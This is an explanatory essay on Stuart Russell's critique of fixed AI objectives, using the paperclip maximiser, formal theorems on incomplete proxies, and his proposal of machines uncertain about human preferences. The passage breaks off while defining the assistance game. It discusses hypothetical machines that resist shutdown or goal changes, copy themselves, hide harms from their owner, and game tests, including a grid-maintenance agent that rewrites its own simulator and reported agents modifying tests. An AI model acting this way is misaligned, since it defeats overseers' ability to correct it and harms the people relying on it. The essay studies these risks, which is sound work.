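# Stuart Russell on the paperclip maximiser and machines that are uncertain about human preferences

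## The paperclip maximiser and the terms of the argument

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined machine, far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and whatever else it can reach into paperclips and paperclip factories, and it destroys humanity because its goal gives no weight to people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the story in 2003, and it has become the standard example of how an artificial intelligence could do enormous harm without malice.

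Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. He wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. He argues, most fully in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), that the paperclip machine exposes a fault in how his whole field designs machines. He proposes instead to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, and so have reason to ask people, defer to them and allow themselves to be switched off.

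### The story and where it came from

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined superintelligence as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He used paperclips twice, first to illustrate a point about motives. A superintelligence might serve humanity with no wish to rebel, but it might equally have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making paperclips, and resist any attempt to change it. He used them again to describe one way that building a superintelligence could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine turns first the Earth and then "increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities".

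Bostrom argues that the machine would resist a change to its goal because an agent judges each option by how well it serves the goals it has now. A paperclip maximiser would not let its programmers switch it to making staples, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom offered this as reassurance, since a superintelligence that starts out friendly would not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness. He thought this was a good reason to build one with an explicit, clearly identified top goal. But by the same argument, a machine with the wrong top goal will keep that goal too, and Russell disagrees with anyone who would rely on writing down the right one.

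Bostrom came back to the example in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made it famous. Here the machine has a job. It manages production in a factory, somebody gives it the final goal of maximising paperclip output, and it ends by converting "increasingly large chunks of the observable universe into paperclips". (Retellings sometimes run the two versions together: Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, puts the factory of the book next to a quotation from the paper.)

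An obvious repair is to limit the goal to ten paperclips. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom answers that a machine which has apparently made ten can always gain something by becoming more certain of the count, and gains nothing by stopping. If it puts the chance of a miscount at one in a million, a better camera might cut that to one in two million, and the goal includes no penalty for adding one. One member of the group objected that anyone who can specify "make ten paperclips" can also specify "and otherwise let the world go on as usual". But "as usual" seems harder to specify than a number of paperclips, because every factory changes the world a little, and the machine would have to separate the changes people mind from the changes they don't.

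The surviving record doesn't show who thought of the paperclip example first. Bostrom credits nobody for it in his paper. According to Ough, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on rationality and AI, both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, and often corresponded. The earliest known use of the example is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians' mailing list on 11 March 2003. Bostrom gave his paper at a conference that summer, but must have written it some time before. Yudkowsky remembers writing an earlier and fuller message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. *Paperclip Maximizer*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, has over the years credited first Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and then Yudkowsky's post.

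### Two lessons from one machine

People draw two lessons from the story. One is that high intelligence can go with any goal, a claim now known as the orthogonality thesis. Paperclips suit the point because hardly anyone cares about them. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* says they were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they carry none of the emotional charge of curing cancer or winning wars. The example is meant to counter the hope that a clever enough machine would realise that paperclips are a silly thing to fill a universe with. The machine uses its intelligence to get paperclips. To judge that goal silly, it would have to measure it against something like life, love or variety, which are not part of the goal.

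The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts the premise but uses it to argue against the worry. In a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 12*, he argues that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that stories of machines bent on conquest project an alpha-male psychology onto intelligence. He is right that intelligence does not bring a lust for power with it, but the paperclip maximiser has no such lust. The story requires only that the machine have an open-ended goal that more matter and fewer interruptions would serve.

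The other lesson is that a harmless-sounding goal omits most of what matters to the people who set it, and a sufficiently capable machine will sacrifice what the goal omits. This can happen even when the goal is not trivial. The LessWrong Wiki describes a hypothetical machine that eliminates cancer by vaporising every human being, and another that measures happiness by counting smiles and so sets about reconfiguring human faces.

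On Bostrom's account, a machine this clever would know what its makers meant, as critics often point out, but that knowledge would change what it does only if its goal were to do what they meant. The warning about omission therefore depends on the orthogonality thesis, because if great intelligence brought good goals with it, the machine would correct a careless instruction by itself. The thesis doesn't establish the warning, since someone could accept that a paperclip maximiser is possible and still expect competent engineers never to build anything like it.

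Russell uses the story to warn about what an objective leaves out. Interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he said that machines certain of their objective give you "the paperclip optimizer, et cetera". Such a machine carries on with the optimal plan for its objective even when people shout that it is destroying the world. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) wrote that these objectives will be "ones that we ourselves have inserted", so the danger does not depend on a machine waking up and inventing its own.

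According to the editors at the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky has since explained that he intended a different story, in which the programmers give the machine one goal and its internal processes converge on another that looks completely arbitrary to humans. The machine makes molecular squiggles that happen to be shaped like paperclips, so the editors renamed it the "squiggle maximizer". Unlike in Russell's version, where the instruction is at fault, a perfect instruction would not have helped in this story, because the machine never adopted it.

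### King Midas and Norbert Wiener

Russell more often uses the older story of King Midas. When the interviewer in AI Podcast's *Stuart Russell* brought up "paperclip scenarios", he answered with Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold. His food, drink and family turn to gold, and he dies of misery and starvation. Russell calls the general difficulty of stating the right objective the King Midas problem, and he has long told the story. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, set it beside the genie in the lamp and the sorcerer's apprentice, with the moral that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He used both Midas and the apprentice again in his first BBC Reith Lecture, as Tomorrow's Company's *Guilty* (2021) recounts.

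The story of King Midas suits Russell's purpose better than the paperclip maximiser in some ways. Midas makes the wish himself and suffers for it, and readers can follow what goes wrong without believing in superintelligence. But the story leaves out the resistance a paperclip maximiser would put up, since the gods who grant the wish don't fight attempts to cancel it.

Russell takes a version with a machine in it from Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed to programs that learned to play checkers and could beat the people who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play and training. He argued that machines that outperform their makers in this way may do damage before anyone understands what they are doing.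 His industrial example closely resembles Bostrom's, which came four decades later. A bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt from unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. In another example, a machine learns strategy from war games whose rules for victory differ from what the country wants, and it wins on points but the country does not survive.

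Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt need to make certain beforehand that the goal they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire". Russell has quoted this sentence for years.

Wiener worried mostly about speed. His bottle factory doesn't resist its owner, who is just slow to notice the problem. Bostrom's machine also acts to prevent people from interrupting it. Russell adds that nobody can follow Wiener's advice. "And the problem is, we can't do that," he told the AI Podcast. When the interviewer pressed him, he allowed that people could in theory specify the full range of human concerns in advance, but thought it extremely unlikely in practice. His view has not softened since: InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of an interview from that autumn, says he regrets adopting the word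 "alignment" because people hear in it a promise of machines that know exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable.

### The terms, with paperclips

Russell's case is partly mathematical and uses terms from economics and probability theory. Suppose Harriet owns a small paperclip factory and a machine called Robbie runs it.

An agent is anything that perceives and acts. Robbie is an agent because it reads the stock level and sets the speed of the wire cutters. Harriet, her company and a thermostat are also agents. Russell notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the word does not imply working on somebody's behalf.

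A preference ranks one outcome above another. Harriet would rather have 2,000 boxes of paperclips and a clean river than 1,000 boxes and a clean river, and she would take either over 2,000 boxes and a river full of acid. Russell uses the word for rankings of complete futures, and of gambles between them, so Harriet's preferences cover everything she cares about.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes she prefers. It might give 12 to the 2,000 boxes with a clean river, 10 to the 1,000 boxes, and −50 to the acid. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, one can treat the agent as having a utility function and choosing the action with the highest expected utility. One of these conditions is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to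 C.

The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If Robbie runs the line overnight, Harriet gets 2,000 boxes for certain, but there is a 10 per cent chance of an acid spill. The expected utility is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−50) = 5.8. Stopping at 1,000 boxes gives a utility of 10 with no risk, so by Harriet's utility function, Robbie should stop.

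A proxy objective is a stated goal that stands in for what people want but covers only part of it. "Make as many boxes as possible" is an example. By that measure, running the line overnight scores 2,000 and stopping scores 1,000, so Robbie runs it without taking the river into account.

The standard model is Russell's name for building machines that optimise a fixed objective supplied by people, as when Harriet types in "as many boxes as possible" and Robbie pursues that objective. In *If We Succeed* he points out that fields well outside AI follow the same pattern, with control theorists minimising a cost function and statisticians minimising a loss. A machine built this way can be uncertain about the world, such as whether the acid will spill, but not about its objective. Russell explained to 80,000 Hours that some machines could not be uncertain about the objective even in principle.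 In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the common kinds of agent have no internal representation of the objective. The reward signal shapes their behaviour from outside, so they have no way to represent the possibility that it is the wrong one.

Prior and posterior are a machine's probabilities before and after it takes in new evidence, and Russell wants machines to have them about the objective itself. Let Robbie begin with a probability of 0.2 that Harriet minds about the river. That is its prior. Then Harriet buys a filter for the waste pipe. An owner who minds would do that with probability 0.8, say, and one who doesn't (she may only want to avoid a fine) with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives

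(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5,

which is Robbie's posterior. The change is enough to alter what Robbie does. If Harriet doesn't mind about the river, the overnight run is worth a full 12 to her, spill or no spill; if she does, it is worth 5.8. On the prior the run averages out at 0.2 × 5.8 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.76, slightly better than the 10 for stopping. On the posterior it falls to 8.9, and Robbie stops the line.

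## Why an objective that leaves things out leads to harm

Robbie stopped the line in the last example only because it gave the river some weight. With boxes as its sole objective, it would have risked the spill. Russell expects failures of this kind to become catastrophic as machines improve. He writes that this requires only "a highly competent machine" and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly. It isn't obvious why competence should make things worse, since a more skilful machine that ignores the river might be expected to damage it by accident less often.

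### Competition for the same resources

The harm follows from Robbie's objective, which counts only paperclips. Suppose one of two plans makes slightly more paperclips by using slightly more of something Harriet needs, such as land, electricity or clean water. Robbie picks that plan because the extra paperclips raise the score and Harriet's loss doesn't lower it. If the plan uses water, Robbie then faces the same choice with the water that is left. The objective has no term for water, so using it up never lowers the score. Robbie keeps making the trade until the water runs out or is no longer useful for making paperclips, and a more skilful machine finds more trades of this kind.

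This happens only to things that compete with paperclips for resources, so Robbie has no reason to interfere with Harriet's taste in music. But land, energy, raw materials and people's time have many uses, and the more ways a machine has to turn things into paperclips, the more things compete with paperclips.

In an invented example of how the harm grows, Harriet has 100 units of resource to split between paperclips (p) and everything else she cares about (q). Her utility is ln p + ln q, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm rises more slowly as a quantity grows and falls steeply as the quantity nears zero, so Harriet cares much more about the first few units of anything than about the ninetieth.

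| Paperclips (p) | Everything else (q) | Harriet's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Suppose Harriet starts in the top row and tells Robbie to maximise p. She is short of paperclips, so each one Robbie adds makes her better off until the even split. At 90 units, her utility is back where it began. Beyond that it keeps falling without limit, because each further tenfold cut in q lowers it by another 2.30.

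A Robbie that could not get past 50 units would look like a great success. A more capable Robbie with the same objective goes from 99 to 99.9, which raises its own score by less than one per cent, while Harriet loses more than twice what she gained between 10 and 50. She could have tested the less capable machine for years and concluded that the objective was fine.

### The theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who worked at Russell's centre in Berkeley, modelled his complaint formally in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). They proved a general version of the claim that an objective that leaves things out leads to harm.

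Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by L attributes that a human cares about. Her utility function U is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. The possible states s of the world are those where C(s) ≤ 0. The function C also rises with every attribute, so once the world reaches this limit, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The human can change the world only through a robot, and she gives it a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The robot then changes the world, by any possible route, until the proxy reaches its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about how the robot finds its route, so their result holds for any algorithm that reaches that maximum.

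Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the robot would not yet have reached its final state.

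Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". That depends on how bad the minimum is. If the law kept 20 of Harriet's units out of Robbie's reach, Robbie would stop at 80 to 20, her utility would be 7.38, and she would be glad she had bought the machine.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. For any level of utility u, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy will bring the human's utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This guarantee holds exactly when, for every u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the human is compact, which means that it is bounded and includes its own edges. Loosely, this means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.

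The proof starts with the set of possible states worth at least u to the human. This set is compact, so the proxy has a maximum on it. In the state where the proxy reaches that maximum, the robot can still lower an omitted attribute, if that attribute is not already at its minimum, and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. So some possible state has a higher proxy value than any state in the set. A robot that raises the proxy as far as it can must eventually exceed the set's maximum, and the state it reaches is then worth less than u to the human.

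Harriet's logarithmic utility satisfies the condition, with ln p and ln q as the attributes. If her utility were p + q, which does not satisfy it, every split would be worth 100 to her, and Robbie could turn everything into paperclips without doing any harm. The logarithms have diminishing returns, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show are enough for the theorem to apply, given some technical conditions. Most of what people care about seems to have diminishing returns too. For example, people with plenty of water will trade a litre of it for almost anything, but not if they are dying of thirst.

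The assumption that every attribute competes with every other is easier to dispute, because some attributes help each other. A factory full of exhausted workers makes fewer paperclips, so Robbie would look after the workers' health even though it isn't part of its objective. But Robbie would do so only until the resources spent on their health could make more paperclips elsewhere, and it would stop altogether once it could replace the workers with machines. Mutual usefulness therefore protects people much less from a strong optimiser than from a weak one.

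The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that letting the human revise it can remove the harm. Harriet should put into the proxy whatever currently gains her the most relative to what she gives up for it, let the robot work for a while, then look again. When she has 10 units of paperclips and 90 of everything else, another unit of paperclips gains her roughly 1/10 and loses her roughly 1/90 in everything else, so "more paperclips" is the right instruction. At 50 units of each, the gain and loss are equal, and she should stop the machine. This method guarantees steady improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and if Harriet can still change its objective or switch it off.

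### How much an objective would have to contain

Designers today rarely write an objective by hand as a list of attributes. More often they train a model on people's choices between pairs of outputs and use its predictions as the score. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) cover this case too in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, because their argument applies to any fixed objective that scores outcomes. They ask how much information about the designer's real preferences such an objective must contain to be safe when a very capable machine pursues it.

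Marklund and colleagues begin with two robots. One runs on a random, untrained network, so it falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary score, and it rearranges the world into something nobody would recognise. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set somewhere between these two results, so causing a catastrophe takes skill.

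Their theorem is a lower bound on information:

information needed ≥ (1/a) × D.

Here a is the best chance a capable machine has of bringing about a particular outcome it aims for. D measures the distance between the safety threshold and what an arbitrary objective would achieve, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/a is there because the safe outcome an objective picks out may turn out to be unattainable, and then the objective has to pick out another.

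How alarming this is depends on the numbers assumed. In the simplest case Marklund and colleagues consider, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose, for illustration, that one outcome in a thousand is safe and that a is one in a billion. For the machine to reach a safe outcome even half the time, D is about 4 bits, and the objective must carry about 4 billion bits of information about what the designer wants. That is half a gigabyte, which would fit on a phone. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure because they suppose that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

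The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. People don't learn preferences that way, since anyone who hears that Harriet objects to acid in the river can guess what she thinks about acid in a lake. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that come in clusters, where knowledge carries over perfectly within a cluster and not at all between clusters, and they argue that the requirement stays very large. They leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorem therefore applies most strongly to a machine that cannot generalise about what people want, whereas today's language models can do so rather well.

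Marklund and colleagues also prove that using a machine with an imperfect objective can be better than using no machine, if the machine is under the right amount of restraint. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Harriet's table follows the same pattern, with its peak in the middle.

Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. The new code would fail the simulator tests, so the agent changes the simulator too. These changes give the agent an excellent score but put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues compare the example to recent reports of coding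 agents that improved their benchmark results by modifying the tests meant to check their work.

Those reports are evidence that trained systems raise their scores in ways nobody wanted, but not that the result is catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of this behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking, are benign, and that designers can typically fix the objective afterwards. They worry that no designer can list all the possible failures in advance. Fixing the objective afterwards works as long as the failure is survivable and the machine doesn't prevent people from making the change.

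### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay switched on

Harriet's best policy was to stop Robbie at the even split. Robbie's objective gives it a reason to prevent her from doing so, because it can't reach 99.9 if she stops it at 50.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that this holds for almost any goal. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, protect their goals from modification and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) uses his favourite example, a chess robot. He argued that without very careful design it would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources, all to play more and better chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro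 (2016) argued more briefly that a robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on. He added that very smart adults kept disputing this.

In Russell's version, a robot is told to fetch the coffee. The robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so it has a reason to preserve itself even though nobody gave it an instinct to do so. Russell defended this argument in a 2019 exchange with Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a decision problem in which a robot, Robbie, gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else. There is a small probability ε that Harriet will switch Robbie off on the way, and Robbie has a button that disables Harriet.

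Robbie's expected reward is 1 − ε if it leaves her alone and 1 if it presses the button, so the best plan includes pressing the button, however small ε is. The calculation involves no hatred, fear or wish for power.

Zador objected that a robot which attacks people runs a considerable risk, because they will fight back. The calculation can easily include this risk. If pressing the button brings a probability r that the coffee never arrives, pressing is worth 1 − r, and Robbie should press only if r is smaller than ε. With a 1 per cent chance of being switched off and a 20 per cent chance of retaliation, Robbie leaves Harriet alone. Zador is right about any robot that people can easily overpower. But Harriet is safe here because the robot is weak, and r shrinks as the robot becomes more capable. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield round its off switch instead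 of killing anyone. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

LeCun's best point was that the robot loses its reason to survive once it has brought the coffee. The argument that a machine will protect itself is much weaker for tasks that finish than for the paperclip maximiser's task, which never does. But even a machine with a finite task may always find a little more to do. For example, one told to make ten paperclips may keep recounting them.

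The argument also assumes that the machine plans. Robbie has to foresee that it might be switched off, compare its options and pick the better one. Many trained agents don't plan this way. The reinforcement-learning agents that worry Russell have no representation of their objective to question, only the habits that training gave them. Such an agent would avoid shutdown if doing so had earned reward in training, or if its habits happened to carry over to that situation, not because it had reasoned that it should protect its off switch. Its behaviour is harder to predict than that of Omohundro's chess robot, and perhaps less dangerous, but there is no guarantee either way.

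Pinker rejects this whole line of thought. In a 2020 debate with Russell hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, he said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet. A bee dies when it stings somebody, because it evolved to serve the colony. In his view, complex systems therefore do not have to preserve themselves, and nobody would buy one that did.

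The iPhone doesn't choose among plans for reaching a goal, so Russell's argument doesn't apply to it. The bee is a better example, and it supports Russell's claim that survival is useful to a machine as a means, which loses its value when the goal is better served without it. The bee gives up its life because its death serves its goal. If Pinker wants a machine that accepts shutdown as readily as the bee accepts death, somebody has to give it a goal that shutdown serves, unlike "fetch the coffee". For machines that plan towards a fixed, unfinished goal, Russell therefore has the stronger case that they can resist shutdown without being built to. Omohundro does allow, with his "unless", that designers who take the trouble may counteract this tendency.

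### What a machine knows and what it does

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker calls the paperclip story "self-refuting". He argues that it requires engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. It also requires a machine that can transmute the elements but can't understand what "make paperclips" meant. Pinker considers working out what a speaker intends and balancing conflicting goals to be part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't forget to install these abilities.

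When Russell wrote this in 2019, machines were poor at working out what speakers intend. They are now good at it, which makes the objection stronger. Any current language model can explain why nobody who asks for paperclips wants the oceans drained, and can predict with some subtlety what a particular customer would mind. A machine that takes requests literally now seems to belong to the time when programmers had to spell everything out.

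Bostrom's answer, that a machine can know a preference without acting on it, applies here too. Suppose Robbie can predict perfectly that Harriet would be horrified by acid in the river. If its objective is to make boxes, it can use that knowledge to hide the acid from her, by choosing which nights to run the line and what to leave out of the morning report. Knowing Harriet better makes Robbie better at pursuing its objective, and whether that is good for her depends only on what the objective is. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell pointed out that when one person asks another for coffee, both understand that it is "not the sole life mission", and that nobody should empty a bank account or walk 300 miles across a desert to get it. A human helper holds back partly because he understands this and partly because he cares about something besides the coffee.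 Pinker's argument gives a reason to expect a machine to understand, but it assumes that the machine would also care, which is odd, since he insists elsewhere that intelligence and goals are separate.

This refutes the claim that understanding what people want is enough, but it doesn't show that today's systems understand and fail to care. Developers train language models to act on what people want as well as to describe it, and that training can draw on the same knowledge that lets a model predict Harriet's horror. If it succeeds, nobody will build the kind of machine that the paperclip maximiser warns about. The coding agents that altered their own tests give some reason to doubt that it will. A model able to rewrite a test so that broken code passes can presumably also explain what tests are for, so these agents probably had the relevant knowledge but didn't act on it. Still, these systems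 mostly do what people ask, and their lapses are far from a single-minded pursuit of test scores.

Pinker has another objection, which applies whatever the machine understands. He says nobody designs anything with a single goal. A car has an engine to get from A to B, but it also has brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. LeCun made the same complaint about Russell's coffee robot. He thought the danger would arise only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines yet "ridiculously stupid" about the objectives they gave them. He would include safeguard terms in the objective and keep the ability to add more. If those failed, he would build another machine to police the rogue one.

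The theorem still applies when goals are added, because it covers any number of attributes as long as the list is incomplete. Cars ran for decades without catalytic converters because nobody had included clean air among the design goals. People noticed the smog and engineers corrected the design. Pinker would expect this of a society in which, he reports, deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks early in the twentieth century. But cars do not resist being redesigned. LeCun's way of adding new terms relies on the machine not resisting either, although its present objective gives it a reason to keep new terms out. The policing machine also needs an objective, which could be wrong.

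Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who moderated the exchange, thought the two sides might differ mostly in how much risk they would accept. LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9 per cent chance that people can fix the objective in time, but Russell would not when everyone's survival is at stake. That seems to explain part of the dispute, but it leaves out Russell's more basic complaint that people are already putting wrong objectives into powerful systems.

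### The case of social media

Russell's usual example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. If it is told to maximise clicks, it can learn what a user likes, but Russell argues that it can also change the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. He thinks this has pushed people towards more extreme views. He told the World Economic Forum (2022) that if you nudge people hundreds of times a day for days on end, "you can move them a ..."

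Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration is partly the omitted-variable argument again. A platform's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. These compete for users' limited attention, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. An equal share gives each of them 5, for a total utility of 20, which is the highest possible. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard to measure, and well-being is harder still. The designers choose to reward revenue and engagement. The optimiser raises each of these to about 7.1 and leaves nothing for diversity and well-being, so the total drops to about 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the model from a starting point with plenty of diversity and well-being, total utility rose at first, levelled off and then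 fell quickly. The same thing happened whichever two attributes they chose to reward.

Facebook's history is a reasonably good example of how an incomplete objective leads to harm. LeCun raised it as proof that companies correct their mistakes. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years before 2019, had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before, and had acted to limit clickbait. Russell answered that this supported his own argument, because Facebook changed the objective after finding it was wrong, and by then had already put it into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. Both men are right. Facebook did choose a bad proxy, and it was able to replace it because the software did nothing to prevent the change. Russell added that the new objective was presumably just as fixed as the old one, and that the company itself was maximising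 profit.

He also compared the damage to what economists call externalities, the harms that fall outside the objective somebody is pursuing. A government can measure a factory's pollution and tax it, but a change in what people believe is much harder to measure.

The theorem does not support the further claim that recommenders change what people want. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model the human's utility function is fixed, so the robot can neglect what she cares about but cannot alter it. The incentive Russell describes also depends on how far ahead the software optimises. A system that picks whatever the user is most likely to click next gains nothing by changing her, though it might change her as a side effect. Only a system that optimises her clicks over weeks or months has an incentive to make her more predictable. Finding out how far real recommenders have shifted anybody's politics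 requires experiments on real feeds. The Facebook episode shows a powerful system with a bad proxy objective, which is all Russell's diagnosis requires of it, but it does not show that the system radicalised its users.

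## Russell's proposal: a machine that must learn what people want

When Facebook found that its objective was wrong, it replaced it with another that was presumably just as fixed. Russell wants machines to treat whatever people write down as evidence of what those people want, so that people don't have to discover each mistake through its consequences.

### The three principles

Russell set out three principles for such machines in *Human Compatible* and restated them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The first is that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. This rules out any goal of the machine's own, such as making paperclips or surviving. Robbie may look after itself only so far as that helps Harriet get what she wants. Robbie also should not adopt her desires as its own. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point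 out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, but that people don't want the robot to want coffee itself.

People often ask Russell whose values he plans to put into the machine. In a book passage that Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, he answers that "putting in values" is the mistake he is trying to avoid. He is concerned with preferences in the economist's sense, which cover "anything from pizza to paradise", and he wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer. This could take billions of models, which he doesn't think excessive because Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles when he wrote the book.

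Russell told Gardels that when preferences conflict, somebody has to make trade-offs, whether that is a machine, the United Nations or God. His example is a machine that maximises the sum of everybody's utilities, which would follow Chinese preferences in matters that affect only Chinese people and American preferences in matters that affect only Americans. This answers the charge that he would impose one culture's tastes on everyone. But adding up utilities is a moral position that many people reject, so the machine would still have at least one value built in. The mathematics below avoids the problem by including only one human.

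The second principle is that the machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. This rules out the fixed objective of the standard model, except where people can state everything relevant, as in chess. The principle also applies to ordinary software. Russell's slides for *Provably Beneficial AI* use the example of an image classifier trained as though all errors were equally bad, so that labelling a person as a gorilla counts as no worse than confusing two breeds of dog. A classifier that was uncertain how much each error mattered would label the safe cases, answer "don't know" to the rest, and ask people for guidance.

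The third principle makes human behaviour the ultimate source of information about human preferences. Neither a designer's list nor a machine's own theory of what is good for people can therefore be final. Robbie may not conclude by reasoning alone that Harriet would be happier with fewer possessions. Russell interprets behaviour broadly, to include commands, permissions, inaction, and the objects and institutions that people have made. The filter on Harriet's waste pipe is evidence of her preferences, as is her silence when Robbie draws water from her well.

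The second and third principles are safe only when combined with the first, because knowing Harriet better would also help a machine pursue some other objective.

### Why uncertainty alone changes nothing

A machine that is unsure what people want will be careful only if it can find out more, so the second principle is not enough by itself.

When deciding about the overnight run, Robbie thinks there is a 0.2 probability that Harriet minds about the river. A night with a spill is worth −50 to her if she minds and 12 if she doesn't, which averages 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × 12 = −0.4. A second robot, certain that a night with a spill is worth exactly −0.4, would value the run at 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 10.76, the same figure that the uncertain Robbie reached. Both robots would run the line, so someone watching couldn't tell which one was uncertain.

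This happens in every such case. If θ stands for one possible account of what Harriet wants, the expected utility of an action a is

Σ P(θ) U(a; θ) = Ū(a),

where Ū is the average of all the possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities. A robot that can't learn more about θ chooses the action with the highest Ū, exactly as if it were certain that Ū was right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this for a robot that has finished its training and works alone. Russell grants the point too, and adds that it no longer holds once the machine can get more evidence.

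Suppose Robbie can ask Harriet about the river before the evening shift and she answers truthfully. If she minds, Robbie stops the line and she gets 10. If she doesn't, Robbie runs it and she gets 12. The average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.6, compared with 10.76 for running the line without asking. Asking therefore raises Harriet's average by 0.84, so Robbie should ask unless the interruption itself would lower it by more than that. The robot with no doubts gains nothing by asking, because no answer would change its plan.

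Russell therefore says that his model differs from the standard one because information about preferences flows from people to machines while the machines are running. For the same reason, a Robbie that has learned everything it expects to learn is back in the standard model, and Russell's critics base their main objection on this.

### The assistance game

Three years before the book came out, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Russell among them, had already given the idea a mathematical form. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Russell now calls it an assistance game. (Hadfield-Menell uses the older name only for the simplest kind of assistance game, with one human and one robot.) The game consists of:

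- S, the possible states of the world;
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to Harriet and to Robbie;
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the next state is s′, given the present state s and what the two of them do;
- Θ, the set of preferences that Harriet might have, of which θ is one;
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the payoff from one round if her preferences are θ;
- P₀(s, θ), the probabilities of each starting state and each θ, which both players know;
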